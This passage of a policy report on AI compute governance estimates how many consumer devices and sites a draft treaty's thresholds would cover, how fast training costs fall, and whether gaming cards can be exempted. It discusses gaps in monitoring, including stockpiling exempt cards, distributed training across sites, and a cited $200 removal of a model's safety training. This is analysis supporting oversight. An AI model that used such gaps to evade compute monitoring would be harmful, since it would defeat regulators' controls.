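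At the top of the scale, the number of sites grows much faster than the number of devices as the threshold falls. The step from Level 1 to Level 2 less than doubles the number of devices but multiplies the number of sites by 14, and the step to Level 3 multiplies the number of sites by another 11. Most of the data-centre chips added at Level 2 are in buildings that already have Level 1 chips, whereas each gaming card added tends to be at a new site.

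The collection rule would cover roughly 20,000 data-centre sites, based on assumptions about how the 40 million H100-equivalents in data centres are spread across sites. If the five largest companies still own 71 per cent and average 50,000 H100-equivalents per site, they have about 570 sites. If 95 per cent of the rest is in sites averaging 5,000 and the other 5 per cent is in small installations averaging 35, there are also about 2,200 medium-sized sites and 16,600 small ones.

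More than four-fifths of those sites are small installations, but they hold only about 1.5 per cent of the computing power. The limit is also tighter than it was when the H100 was the leading chip. Two servers with eight H100s each total exactly 16 H100-equivalents, which is within the limit. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s totals 20, so a company that buys one would have to move it to a monitored facility.

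Some collections of consumer hardware would also exceed the limit. If the 16.3 million devices outside homes average 100 TFLOP/s, a site needs 159 of them to exceed the limit, so there can be at most about 100,000 such sites. The number must be far lower, since most offices and cafés have only a few dozen machines. A reasonable guess is 8,000, mainly rental services, universities, large employers and warehouses. About 3,000 of these probably also have data-centre chips, so counting each site once gives a combined total of 25,000, with a range of 10,000 to 55,000.

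A Level 4 device rule would therefore cover about 1,100 times as many sites as the collection rule. Almost no household would exceed the collection limit, because doing so would take 76 RTX 5090s. But the collection rule needs a minimum speed for the devices it adds up. Without one, a company with 3,200 office laptops at 5 TFLOP/s each would exceed the limit.

### Even the large sites are hard to find

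*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough public search for large AI sites. The search used Google, company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and records of notable AI models to compile a dataset of about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Pilz and colleagues compared the dataset's total performance with chip production and sales, and estimate that it covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

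The dataset includes only systems that had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer when they began operating. In March 2025 the leader was Colossus, which xAI built with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 H100s, or 125 times the treaty's limit. Otus, the research machine with 108 H100s, has almost seven times the limit but would have been far too small for the dataset.

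If the missing systems were about the same size as the known ones, there would be 2,500 to 5,000 systems rather than 500. The missing ones may well be larger, because cloud companies publish little about individual buildings. Google, for example, uses its TPUs internally and says little about where they are. Pilz and colleagues covered the most prominent systems better, but still found only about half of those used for the 25 largest training runs on record.

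The dataset is more reliable on broad shares. In it, the United States has about 75 per cent of performance and China about 15 per cent. Epoch's separate estimate from customs records is 72 per cent for the United States and about 10 per cent for China, although it covers all AI chips rather than only those in large systems. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, as the share of governments and universities fell. The dataset may still overstate the public share, because public institutions usually announce their machines and companies often don't.

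Regulators could get better information than researchers by requiring chip sellers to disclose their customers. Still, public searches are least likely to find the small installations that make up most of the 20,000 data-centre sites.

### Changing the wording of the rule

Changing a few words in a rule can change the count as much as moving the threshold by a whole level. The next table counts only consumer devices, in millions.

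| A device counts if it passes | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and memory | 16 | 52 | 247 | 835 |
| Speed or memory | 260 | 320 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Both, and its owner can run training software | 16 | 49 | 143 | 379 |

An "or" rule at Level 3 would cover 16 times as many devices as an "and" rule. The "or" rule would include 104 million consoles with 16 GB of shared memory, all 48 million Copilot+ laptops and about 78 million Macs, if 65 per cent of those in use have at least 16 GB. Gaming cards add about 27 million, and workstations and similar machines another seven million. The Level 3 and Level 4 figures leave out phones, some of which have 12 or 16 GB, so the true totals are higher. At Levels 5 and 6, the two billion phones with 8 GB make up most of the totals, so the difference in minimum speed hardly changes them.

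Counting only trainable devices has the opposite effect, mainly at Levels 5 and 6. It removes the consoles at both levels and most of the phones at Level 6.

A rule could also apply only to devices sold after it takes effect. At Level 4, such a rule would cover about 18 million gaming cards in its first year, if makers ship 40 million boards and 45 per cent meet the threshold. Consoles, Macs and workstations might add four million, for a total of about 22 million consumer devices. The 52 million already in use would be exempt.

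The RTX 5070 was in 2.23 per cent of surveyed Steam systems in November 2025, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070*. A year later it was in 3.68 per cent. If the number of Steam PCs stayed the same, a rule that applied only to cards sold from November 2025 would now cover only about two-fifths of these cards, even though the model was less than a year old when the rule began.

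Data centres renew their stock much faster. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in 2027 will provide about 60 per cent of all data-centre computing power sold by the end of that year. A rule that applied only to new sales would therefore cover most data-centre capacity within a year, while most gaming cards would remain exempt for several years.

### Which errors matter most?

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their central values. It starts with the largest effect.

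| Source of error | Central value | Alternatives | Estimate affected | Result (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory split on Steam | Shares of named cards | Valve's memory table | Consumer devices at Level 3 | 16 becomes 25 or 32 |
| Devices per owner | 1.15 | 1.05 or 1.6 | Households at Level 4 | 27 becomes 30 or 21 |
| Active Steam PCs | 130 million | 100 or 160 million | Consumer devices at Level 4 | 52 becomes 47 or 56 |
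| Service life of a graphics card | 5 years | 3 or 7 years | Consumer devices at Level 5 | 247 becomes 230 or 257 |

The memory split has the largest effect because Valve's memory table is so unstable. In September 2026 the table showed 24 GB cards in 5.5 per cent of Steam PCs. By November the figure was 2.32 per cent, according to HardverFokusz.hu. That drop is too large and too quick to be explained by gamers discarding their cards. If every card with at least 16 GB counts as fast enough for Level 3, the total is 25 million devices with November's table and 32 million with September's.

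The average number of devices per owner affects only the household and site counts, not the device count. If it were 1.6, many enthusiasts would have several fast cards, and the household count would be about a quarter lower. A survey could settle this more easily than the other three, since it would only have to ask people what they own.

The central estimate is the geometric mean of the Steam and shipment counts, so if either count is off by some factor, the estimate is off by only the square root of that factor. Cutting the number of Steam PCs by 23 per cent therefore lowers the gaming count by 12 per cent. The choice of month has a smaller effect, as using September's survey instead of August's would add about three million devices at Level 4.

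Service life has the smallest effect of the four. Even at Level 5, where older cards still meet the threshold, changing it from three to seven years moves the consumer total by only about 11 per cent.

Several uncertainties outside the table are larger than some in it. Using Steam alone would give 38 million consumer devices at Level 4, and using shipments alone would give 75 million. At Level 6, between 150 million and 600 million phones could pass, and that difference of 450 million is larger than the total number of consumer devices at Level 5. For the collection rule, the main uncertainty is how much computing power is in small installations. If they held 2 per cent of the computing power outside the five largest companies instead of 5 per cent, the number of data-centre sites would fall from 20,000 to about 9,000. At 10 per cent, it would rise to about 36,000.

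## How fast are capable models coming within reach of these devices?

If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold a year, then in about 2033 one Level 2 card will need 90 days to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. If it falls sixfold a year, the date is early 2031. A Level 5 device would reach the same point one to two years later. Running a model is much easier than training one. In 2025, models that fit on one top gaming card were only 6 to 12 months behind the best models anywhere.

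Three separate trends are bringing capable models within reach of consumer devices: developers need less computing to train a model to a given ability, makers sell faster devices with more memory, and companies release better models that anyone can download. The first two bring training closer to consumer hardware, while the third lets people skip most of the training.

### How quickly does training get cheaper?

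The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compares hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year and a 22,000-fold reduction over the whole period.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the rate at about sixfold. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into one ability score per model, then related that score to training compute:

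C = k × ln F + b

Here C is the ability score, F is the model's training FLOP, k is how much the score rises with extra computing, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the FLOP needed for the same score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models. The FLOP needed for the same score therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

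Most of the uncertainty is in k. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold fall and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also assume the same rate at 10^21 FLOP as at 10^25, because they lack the data to test whether it differs. This assumption matters a great deal here because consumer devices work at or below 10^21 FLOP.

The computing needed to match an ability that some model already has may fall faster than these figures suggest. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because their own FLOP can understate the computing behind them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast later developers reduce the computing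 needed to match an existing score. Its median estimate is 16-fold a year, and its forecast for the following year is about twentyfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

Critics of the MIRI estimate replied that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests. The choice of starting model can also exaggerate the fall in training compute. In data from Epoch AI, Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025, and Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher about six months later with 5.8 × 10^24. Grok 4 was probably an inefficient way to reach that score even when it was new, since training methods did not improve 86-fold in half a year.

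Even the sixfold rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts a severalfold fall each year, possibly tenfold or more, but notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

The latest evidence comes from Anthropic, whose chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This figure is an upper limit, not a yearly rate, so it cannot replace the threefold or sixfold figure, but it does mean that outsiders had been overestimating how much compute it takes to train a frontier model.

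Some readers took the news as a setback for treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) suggests that there may already be enough unmonitored computing power to be dangerous, or that there soon will be. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models and may leave out the strongest. Consumer hardware falls far short in either case, since 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 160,000 Level 2 cards.

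Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that legislators lower the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This tenfold cut offsets 2.1 years of progress at a rate of threefold a year, or 1.3 years at sixfold a year.

### Do small training runs gain as much?

The 22,000-fold gain probably does not hold for small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce it by experiment. They trained models of up to 29 million parameters, removed one modern improvement at a time and measured how much more computing the model then needed. Together, the improvements reduced the computing needed by a factor of only 7.9. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text and models that use only some of their parameters at a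 time raised that factor to about 76.

They say this is because the most important improvements save more computation at larger scales. The largest improvement was the switch around 2017 from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time, to transformers, which nearly all current language models use. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold for a weak model and 29-fold for a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that trend to the large training runs of 2023 and estimate a total saving of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. They conclude that, for small developers, progress in algorithms has been much closer to progress in hardware, which they put at about 32-fold a decade.

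A 90-day run on a consumer device falls between their tiny experiments and the large runs in size. They give a saving of about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP and 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A straight line between those points on a logarithmic scale gives about 1,100-fold for a Level 2 device and 480-fold for a Level 5 device. Over 11 years, these savings average between 1.7-fold and 1.9-fold a year.

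GPT-2 offers a rough check at the right scale. Training the nanochat model that passed GPT-2's score in January 2026 took about a sixth of the computing that OpenAI used in 2019, a fall of 1.3-fold a year. If GPT-2 took ten times as much computing as this assumes, as some estimates suggest, the rate is 1.8-fold. Nanochat is a low-budget project, so a well-funded team might have done better, but even the higher figure is well below threefold.

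*Algorithmic progress in language models* provides evidence on the other side. It tested whether improvements had changed how performance grows with scale, and found the effect negligible. It fitted curves to published results, whereas Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments, which isolate causes better. But their largest model was tiny, they ran no experiments on training data, and they covered methods only up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. If most progress now comes from better data, as Epoch AI suspects, small developers may gain more than before, because many good datasets are free to download.

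Small-scale progress could also speed up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and illustrates it with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

In the paper's model, capability (C) depends on the quality of the available algorithms (A) and training compute (T). Once A exceeds T, a developer gains nothing from further improvements in A. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scales *because* they were scaling up. If a treaty banned large training runs, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work on small ones.

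### From 10^24 FLOP to one graphics card

Training a model to match a leading 2025 model on Epoch AI's capabilities index takes roughly 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-8B took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies about 35 trillion training tokens. If Alibaba used as much text for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses three billion parameters per token, the main training run took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The hosted version of that model scores 144.9 on the index, about the same as the 144.7 of Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship in August 2025.

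If the FLOP needed falls by a factor r each year, the wait until it fits a device's 90-day training budget is

years = ln(10^24 ÷ budget) ÷ ln r.

A Level 2 device at 40 per cent utilisation performs 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP in 90 days, so the compute required has to fall about 1,600-fold. If it falls threefold a year, that takes ln 1,600 ÷ ln 3, or 6.7 years. The table gives the wait at four annual rates: 1.8-fold for small runs, the older threefold estimate, the newer sixfold one, and MIRI's twentyfold.

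| Level | Fall in cost needed | 1.8-fold a year | Threefold | Sixfold | Twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320-fold | 9.8 years | 5.3 years | 3.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 2 | 1,600-fold | 12.6 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3,200-fold | 13.7 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6,400-fold | 14.9 | 8.0 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 16,000-fold | 16.5 | 8.8 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 64,000-fold | 18.8 | 10.1 | 6.2 | 3.7 |

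The wait depends much more on the assumed rate than on the level. At a threefold rate, the wait is 2.1 years longer for Level 5 than for Level 2. For Level 2, lowering the rate from sixfold to 1.8-fold adds more than eight years. The twentyfold column is the least suitable for someone training alone at home, because it includes gains from copying larger models.

The projection assumes that the rate stays constant for years and that the owner uses one device for 90 days. Someone with 16 RTX 5090s could do it 2.5 years sooner at a threefold yearly rate, or 1.5 years sooner at a sixfold rate, if the cards lost no time exchanging data. Using 8-bit arithmetic as effectively as Luo and colleagues did would triple the Level 2 budget and save another year at the threefold rate.

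Memory could delay the arrival of capable models on these devices. The best use of a Level 5 budget is a model with about 0.7 billion parameters, and no one knows whether a model that small can hold all the abilities that a 35-billion-parameter model has today. The projection also leaves out failed attempts.

Each tenfold increase in the compute an ability requires today delays its arrival on these devices by 2.1 years if that requirement falls threefold a year, or by 1.3 years if it falls sixfold. An ability that requires 10^26 FLOP now, the ceiling for most of the 2026 Claude models, would reach a Level 2 card in about 2037 at the slower rate or 2033 at the faster one.

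### Faster cards

Gaming cards have improved much more slowly than training methods, especially in the middle of the price range. The next table compares cards from Nvidia's 2020 generation with their 2025 successors.

| Tier | 2020 card | 2025 card | Growth in rated speed per year | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | RTX 3090, 71.2 TFLOP/s | RTX 5090, 209.5 TFLOP/s | 28% | 24 to 32 |
| High | RTX 3080, 59.5 | RTX 5080, 112.6 | 16% | 10 to 16 |
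| Middle | RTX 3070, 40.6 | RTX 5070, 61.7 | 10% | 8 to 12 |

The top graphics card's memory grew by only a third in more than four years, and the 2026 memory shortage gives makers a reason not to increase it further. Single products can still improve suddenly. Apple's fastest Mac became about four times as fast in 2026 when Apple added matrix units, though this was a one-time gain.

Growth of 28 per cent a year would shorten the wait for the 10^24 ability from 6.7 years to 5.5 at threefold, and from 4.1 to 3.6 at sixfold, for someone who always owns the latest top card. It would shorten the wait for the owner of a mid-range card by about seven months at threefold and three months at sixfold.

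Faster hardware has a larger effect on the number of devices at each level. If speeds rise 16 per cent a year, the successor to the RTX 5080 would reach the Level 2 speed around 2029. At 10 per cent a year, the successor to the RTX 5070 would reach the Level 3 speed around 2030. Mid-range cards far outsell top ones, so the Level 3 total could then grow quickly, provided those cards also have 16 GB.

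### When would a rule cover a million devices?

A rule covering every device that could train the 10^24 ability in 90 days would need a speed threshold that fell every year as methods improved. In the count, the consumer total first exceeds one million at Level 2 (1.9 million), ten million at Level 3 (16 million) and a hundred million at Level 5 (247 million, or 143 million without devices whose owners cannot run training software).

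The table gives the year when the rule would first cover each number of consumer devices. These years account for hardware growth of 28 per cent a year for the fastest million devices, 16 per cent for the fastest ten million and 10 per cent for the fastest hundred million.

| Consumer devices covered | 1.8-fold a year | Threefold | Sixfold | Twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2035 | 2032 | 2030 | 2029 |
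| 10 million | 2037 | 2033 | 2031 | 2029 |
| 100 million | 2041 | 2035 | 2032 | 2030 |

Without hardware growth, the threefold dates would be 2033, 2034 and 2035, and the sixfold dates would be 2031, 2031 and 2032. These dates assume ownership stays at today's level, so a larger installed base would make them somewhat earlier.

The starting date is very uncertain, but the number of qualifying devices then grows quickly at most of these rates. Going from one million devices to a hundred million takes about two and a half years at the threefold rate and a year and a half at the sixfold rate. If a legislature waited until a million devices qualified, it would have little time to debate before the rule reached ordinary households.

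Data-centre chips would reach this point first. At the threefold rate, one H100 could train the ability in 90 days about 17 months before a Level 2 card could. Companies already have about 15 million chips at least as fast as an H100.

### Running a model takes much less

The dates above are for training a model from scratch. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI measured how far the best downloadable models that fit on a single top gaming graphics card lag behind the best models overall.

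| Measure | What it tests | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 |
| LMArena | Users' votes between two anonymous answers | 12.4 |

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. Consistent with this, the LMArena figure, which is based on users' preferences rather than a fixed set of questions, is the largest of the four. The LMArena gap was narrowing, though, because small open models were gaining 125 points a year and frontier models 80.

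The comparison covers models of up to 28 billion parameters on a 24 GB card and 40 billion on a 32 GB card, with 4-bit weights and room for about 8,000 tokens of text. Models that reason at length can write 20,000 tokens, which takes about 8 GB more memory. On a 32 GB card such as the RTX 5090, that would cut the largest possible model from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion.

One model in Epoch AI's 2026 data allows a rough update. The hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B came out in February 2026, and its weights would fit on an RTX 5090 in 4-bit form. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3 was the first model to pass its score, in April 2025. The ten-month lag is within the earlier range, though the score's margin of error could change it by several months.

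Open models are closer to the frontier when models of all sizes are included. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 they trailed by four months on average, or six if an open model counts as catching up only when its central score is strictly higher. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. The real gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best models. Many of these models are too big for a gaming card. One of Alibaba's has 397 billion parameters, and its weights would take up more than 200 GB even at 4 bits.

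Smaller devices can also run models that would have been the best available a year earlier. The next table gives the GPQA-Diamond scores of three open models from Epoch AI's data and the date when a frontier model first matched each score.

| Open model | Released | Score | Frontier reached it | Weights at 4 bits | First level with enough memory | Devices at that level (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
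| EXAONE 4.0, 32 billion parameters | July 2025 | 74% | December 2024 | 17 GB | 2 | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 62% | September 2024 | 12 GB | 3 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | May 2025 | 61% | September 2024 | 4 GB | 5 | 143 |

If one science test is a fair measure of ability, the number of devices covered by a rule based on running models with these abilities would therefore already have passed one million, ten million and a hundred million. At their levels, the two smaller models leave little memory for long conversations. The last column includes only devices whose owners can install the software.

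DeepSeek made the eight-billion-parameter model by further training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on the outputs of DeepSeek's own, much larger model. Alibaba had already paid for most of the training. Further training can make a model much more capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index, although they were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training. Anthropic, however, used reinforcement learning on a scale that no hobbyist could match.

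Hobbyists can, however, fine-tune models with adapters, because a Level 5 device can adapt an eight-billion-parameter model in less than a day. A rule meant to cover everyone who can *modify* a model with last year's frontier scores would already cover about 143 million consumer devices, even if hardware and algorithms improved no further.

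## Can a rule leave consumer devices out?

At present a rule can exempt consumer devices and still cover most of the computing power that matters for large training runs. This approach will become less effective as capable models need less hardware, and there is no workable replacement. Visiting every site with a Level 4 device once a year would take about 93,000 inspectors, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has about 280 for nuclear facilities worldwide.

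### The case for an exemption

Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving out small-scale computing largely because monitoring it could harm the people monitored. People use computers for their politics, health care, friendships and work, so a regulator who can see what a home computer is processing can learn far more than whether it is training a model. Central control over computing also gives powerful people a way to suppress dissent or shape regulation for their own benefit. These risks are smaller if a rule covers only data centres, because it affects very little of the world's computing. In 2022, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips produced and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

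Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach the same recommendation by weighing costs against benefits. They study a proposed security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and either prove how the owner had used the chip or block forbidden uses. They would put one on powerful data-centre chips but probably exempt gaming cards.

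They argue that governments and large companies could not use gaming cards on a large scale without inspectors or intelligence agencies noticing. Criminals and hobbyists could get only enough computing to fine-tune or run a model. If the strongest models' weights were secure, these people would have nothing very dangerous to run. If small amounts of computing turned out to be dangerous anyway, restricting new cards would come too late, because recalling the cards already sold would be impractical. In either case, restrictions would achieve little, and they would add paperwork and harm trade.

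The step about secure weights is the weakest, because companies publish the weights of many strong models, and in early 2026 the best of these were only about four months behind the frontier. The point about recalls is stronger. Paying $550, the price of a new RTX 5070, for each of the 39 million gaming processors at Level 4 would cost about $21 billion, which a group of rich countries could afford. But they would first have to find the cards, most of which are in private homes.

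Baker and colleagues add a practical reason. Many of the methods for checking how people use AI chips rely on random samples and approximate measurements, so a small violation can fall within the margin of error. Whistleblowers and staff interviews also work less well for small clusters, which need only a few people to run them. Baker and colleagues therefore limit their proposals to operations that use thousands of chips for months, though they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale. To check operations as small as 100 gaming cards, inspectors would have to check consumer hardware.

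### Sixteen H100s is already a hard limit

The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents exempts almost every household, but it would be difficult to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

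Even so, they say the limit may have to fall to eight. Eight H100s would need at least four years to reach the treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP, twice as long as 16 would. Halving the limit would mostly affect companies and laboratories with one or two servers. It would hardly affect homes, since an owner would need 38 RTX 5090s to exceed the lower limit.

Better training methods are a larger threat to the exemption. If the computing needed for a given model falls threefold a year, the largest collection of chips that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would shrink to a single RTX 5090 in about four years and to a card at the Level 4 minimum in a little over five. Scher and colleagues agree that without limits on research, any verification system that isn't draconian would last only a few years, because ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous.

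Their treaty would therefore restrict research into better AI methods. Hobbyists could keep their graphics cards, but some researchers would have to stop work. People who want to exempt consumer devices permanently have to accept such a restriction, expect progress to slow for other reasons, or believe that models trainable at home will never be very dangerous.

Aarne and Petrie take roughly the last position. They argue that the same advances help developers with far more computing power, who will stay ahead and can use their stronger models to build defences. On this view, a regulator only has to keep up with the frontier. That may work for cyberattacks, where a stronger model can find and fix weaknesses first. Scher and colleagues doubt it works for biological weapons, which may remain much easier to use than to defend against.

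Barnett (2026) thinks, in *The Closing Window*, that governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. In that case, neither an exemption nor a lower threshold would help much.

### What an exemption already leaves out

Some risks do not depend on future progress. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used one graphics processor to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model Meta released in 2023. The altered model answered the vast majority of harmful requests. Any rule that exempts single devices will not cover fine-tuning of this kind.

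A similar gap exists for running models. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. Three Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each could hold them, but their combined speed is less than a tenth of an H100's.

Including consumer devices would do little to close either gap. About 143 million devices can already fine-tune a small model, and an inspector who found one would learn nothing about how its owner had used it. A government worried about fine-tuning would do better to influence which weights companies publish. Barnett classifies the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

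### A million gaming cards

Large purchases are a more serious objection, because a buyer could combine exempt cards into a data centre. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by an American think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines this for China. Its authors modelled purchases up to 2035 in three scenarios:

| Scenario | How Chinese buyers obtain cards | IAPS's assessment |
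|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Legal imports, kept small enough to avoid new export controls | Likely if controls on Chinese chip-making mostly work |
| Massive investment | Very large legal imports with few obstacles | Implausible, since the US would respond; an upper bound |
| Improved enforcement | Fewer legal imports, plus smuggling | Depends on tighter US policy |

IAPS estimates that a well-funded buyer could acquire hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better enforcement could cut that number by about two-thirds. The study also cites news reports that Chinese workshops were already refitting gaming cards for AI work and that resellers were stockpiling them.

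High-end gaming cards are attractive because they cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. But IAPS expects data-centre chips to train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. Gaming cards have slower memory and lower peak speeds, and their shape and driver software do not suit data centres. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to keep them that way, since it earns more from data-centre chips.

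IAPS concludes that the stockpile could be used to reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, quickly, but not to keep up with the frontier. The stockpile would probably provide at most a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips. The study predates GPT-5's release in 2025, so its account of the frontier is out of date, but its conclusion about GPT-4 is easy to check. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 20 per cent utilisation, 100,000 cards at the Level 4 minimum would perform that many operations in under eight months.

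Aarne and Petrie argue that a stockpile becomes more obvious as its share of the market grows. By that reasoning, a stockpile of a million RTX 5090s, the top card, would be noticeable. Building it over ten years would take 100,000 cards a year, about a ninth of the estimated yearly supply. The same number of purchases spread across all Level 4 cards would be only 0.5 per cent of the roughly 20 million that makers ship each year, and could easily go unnoticed in sales figures.

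The cards would be easier to spot once installed, because a hundred thousand RTX 5070s would draw about 25 megawatts. Even if each card is counted at the Level 4 minimum, together they would have more than 300 times the computing power the draft treaty allows. A rule on collections would cover the stockpile even if it exempted every household. Bulk buying is thus a good reason not to exempt gaming cards as a product, but a weak reason to register people who own one or two.

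### Do small devices add up?

Volunteers' home computers have together supplied a great deal of computing power before. In spring 2020, people joined Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move, to help with COVID-19 research. At its peak, the project used about 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million ordinary processor cores, with a combined speed of roughly one million TFLOP/s. That equals about 15,000 H100s when compared by shader speed, the appropriate measure for this kind of work.

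The project worked because it could divide the simulations into separate jobs, each of which a volunteer's computer could finish without waiting for the others. Training one model is different, because every participant's changes to the weights have to reach the others. If the owners of 280,000 Level 4 cards, less than 1 per cent of all such cards, joined a project today, they would supply the speed of 14,000 H100s. But a 12 GB card can fully train only a very small model, and a larger model would have to be split between homes with slow connections.

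Running a model is closer to protein folding than training one is, because if the model fits on one card, thousands of people can each run a copy and pool the answers. Small devices are therefore easier to combine for running models than for training them.

Recent projects have nevertheless trained large models over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run up to that point, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave without approval, and a blockchain system rewarded useful contributions. The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost half the level at which the draft treaty would ban training. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre in 2023.

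The participants were not using home computers, however. Lidin and colleagues expected each one to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips.

| Project | Year | Hardware per participant | Speed per participant (H100-equivalents) | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home | 2020 | Mostly home computers | far below 1 | none |
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | Typically eight H100s | 8 | 6 × 10^22 |
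| Covenant-72B | 2026 | At least eight B200s | 20 or more | 4.8 × 10^23 |

One Covenant participant needed the speed of about 95 RTX 5090s, which would have exceeded the treaty's limit on its own. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run, used up to 112 H100s and accepted only approved contributors, each of whom would have been within the limit. The treaty would still cover them because it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but an inspector would first have to discover that they were working together.

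Rahman modelled dispersed training and found that it could exceed current thresholds. Possible responses include lower limits on unmonitored clusters and more intelligence work, though Barnett expects lower limits to make tracking harder and more intrusive. Ansari describes a more sceptical critic, Mueller, who regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing. On this view, governing it as a general capability would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best.

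Covenant-72B does not support such a broad conclusion. It shows that data-centre chips in different buildings can work together, which makes a rule on collections harder to enforce, but it provides little evidence about gaming cards. Aarne and Petrie doubt that training very powerful models across large numbers of home computers will ever be feasible. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious and say that no basic fact rules out linking many gaming cards. So far the hardware in these projects has become more powerful, which supports Aarne and Petrie's view, but six years ago nobody was training models of this size over the internet.

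### How many inspectors?

Existing inspectorates give some idea of what is practical. The figures in the table are rounded, and the inspection figures vary from year to year.

| System | What it covers | Number covered | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Declared nuclear facilities | over 700 | about 3,000, including smaller locations |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Industrial sites open to inspection | about 5,000 | about 240 |
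| US firearms licensing | Dealers, makers and collectors | about 130,000 | under 10,000 |
| US drone registration | Registered drones | 0.8 to 1 million | no routine inspections |

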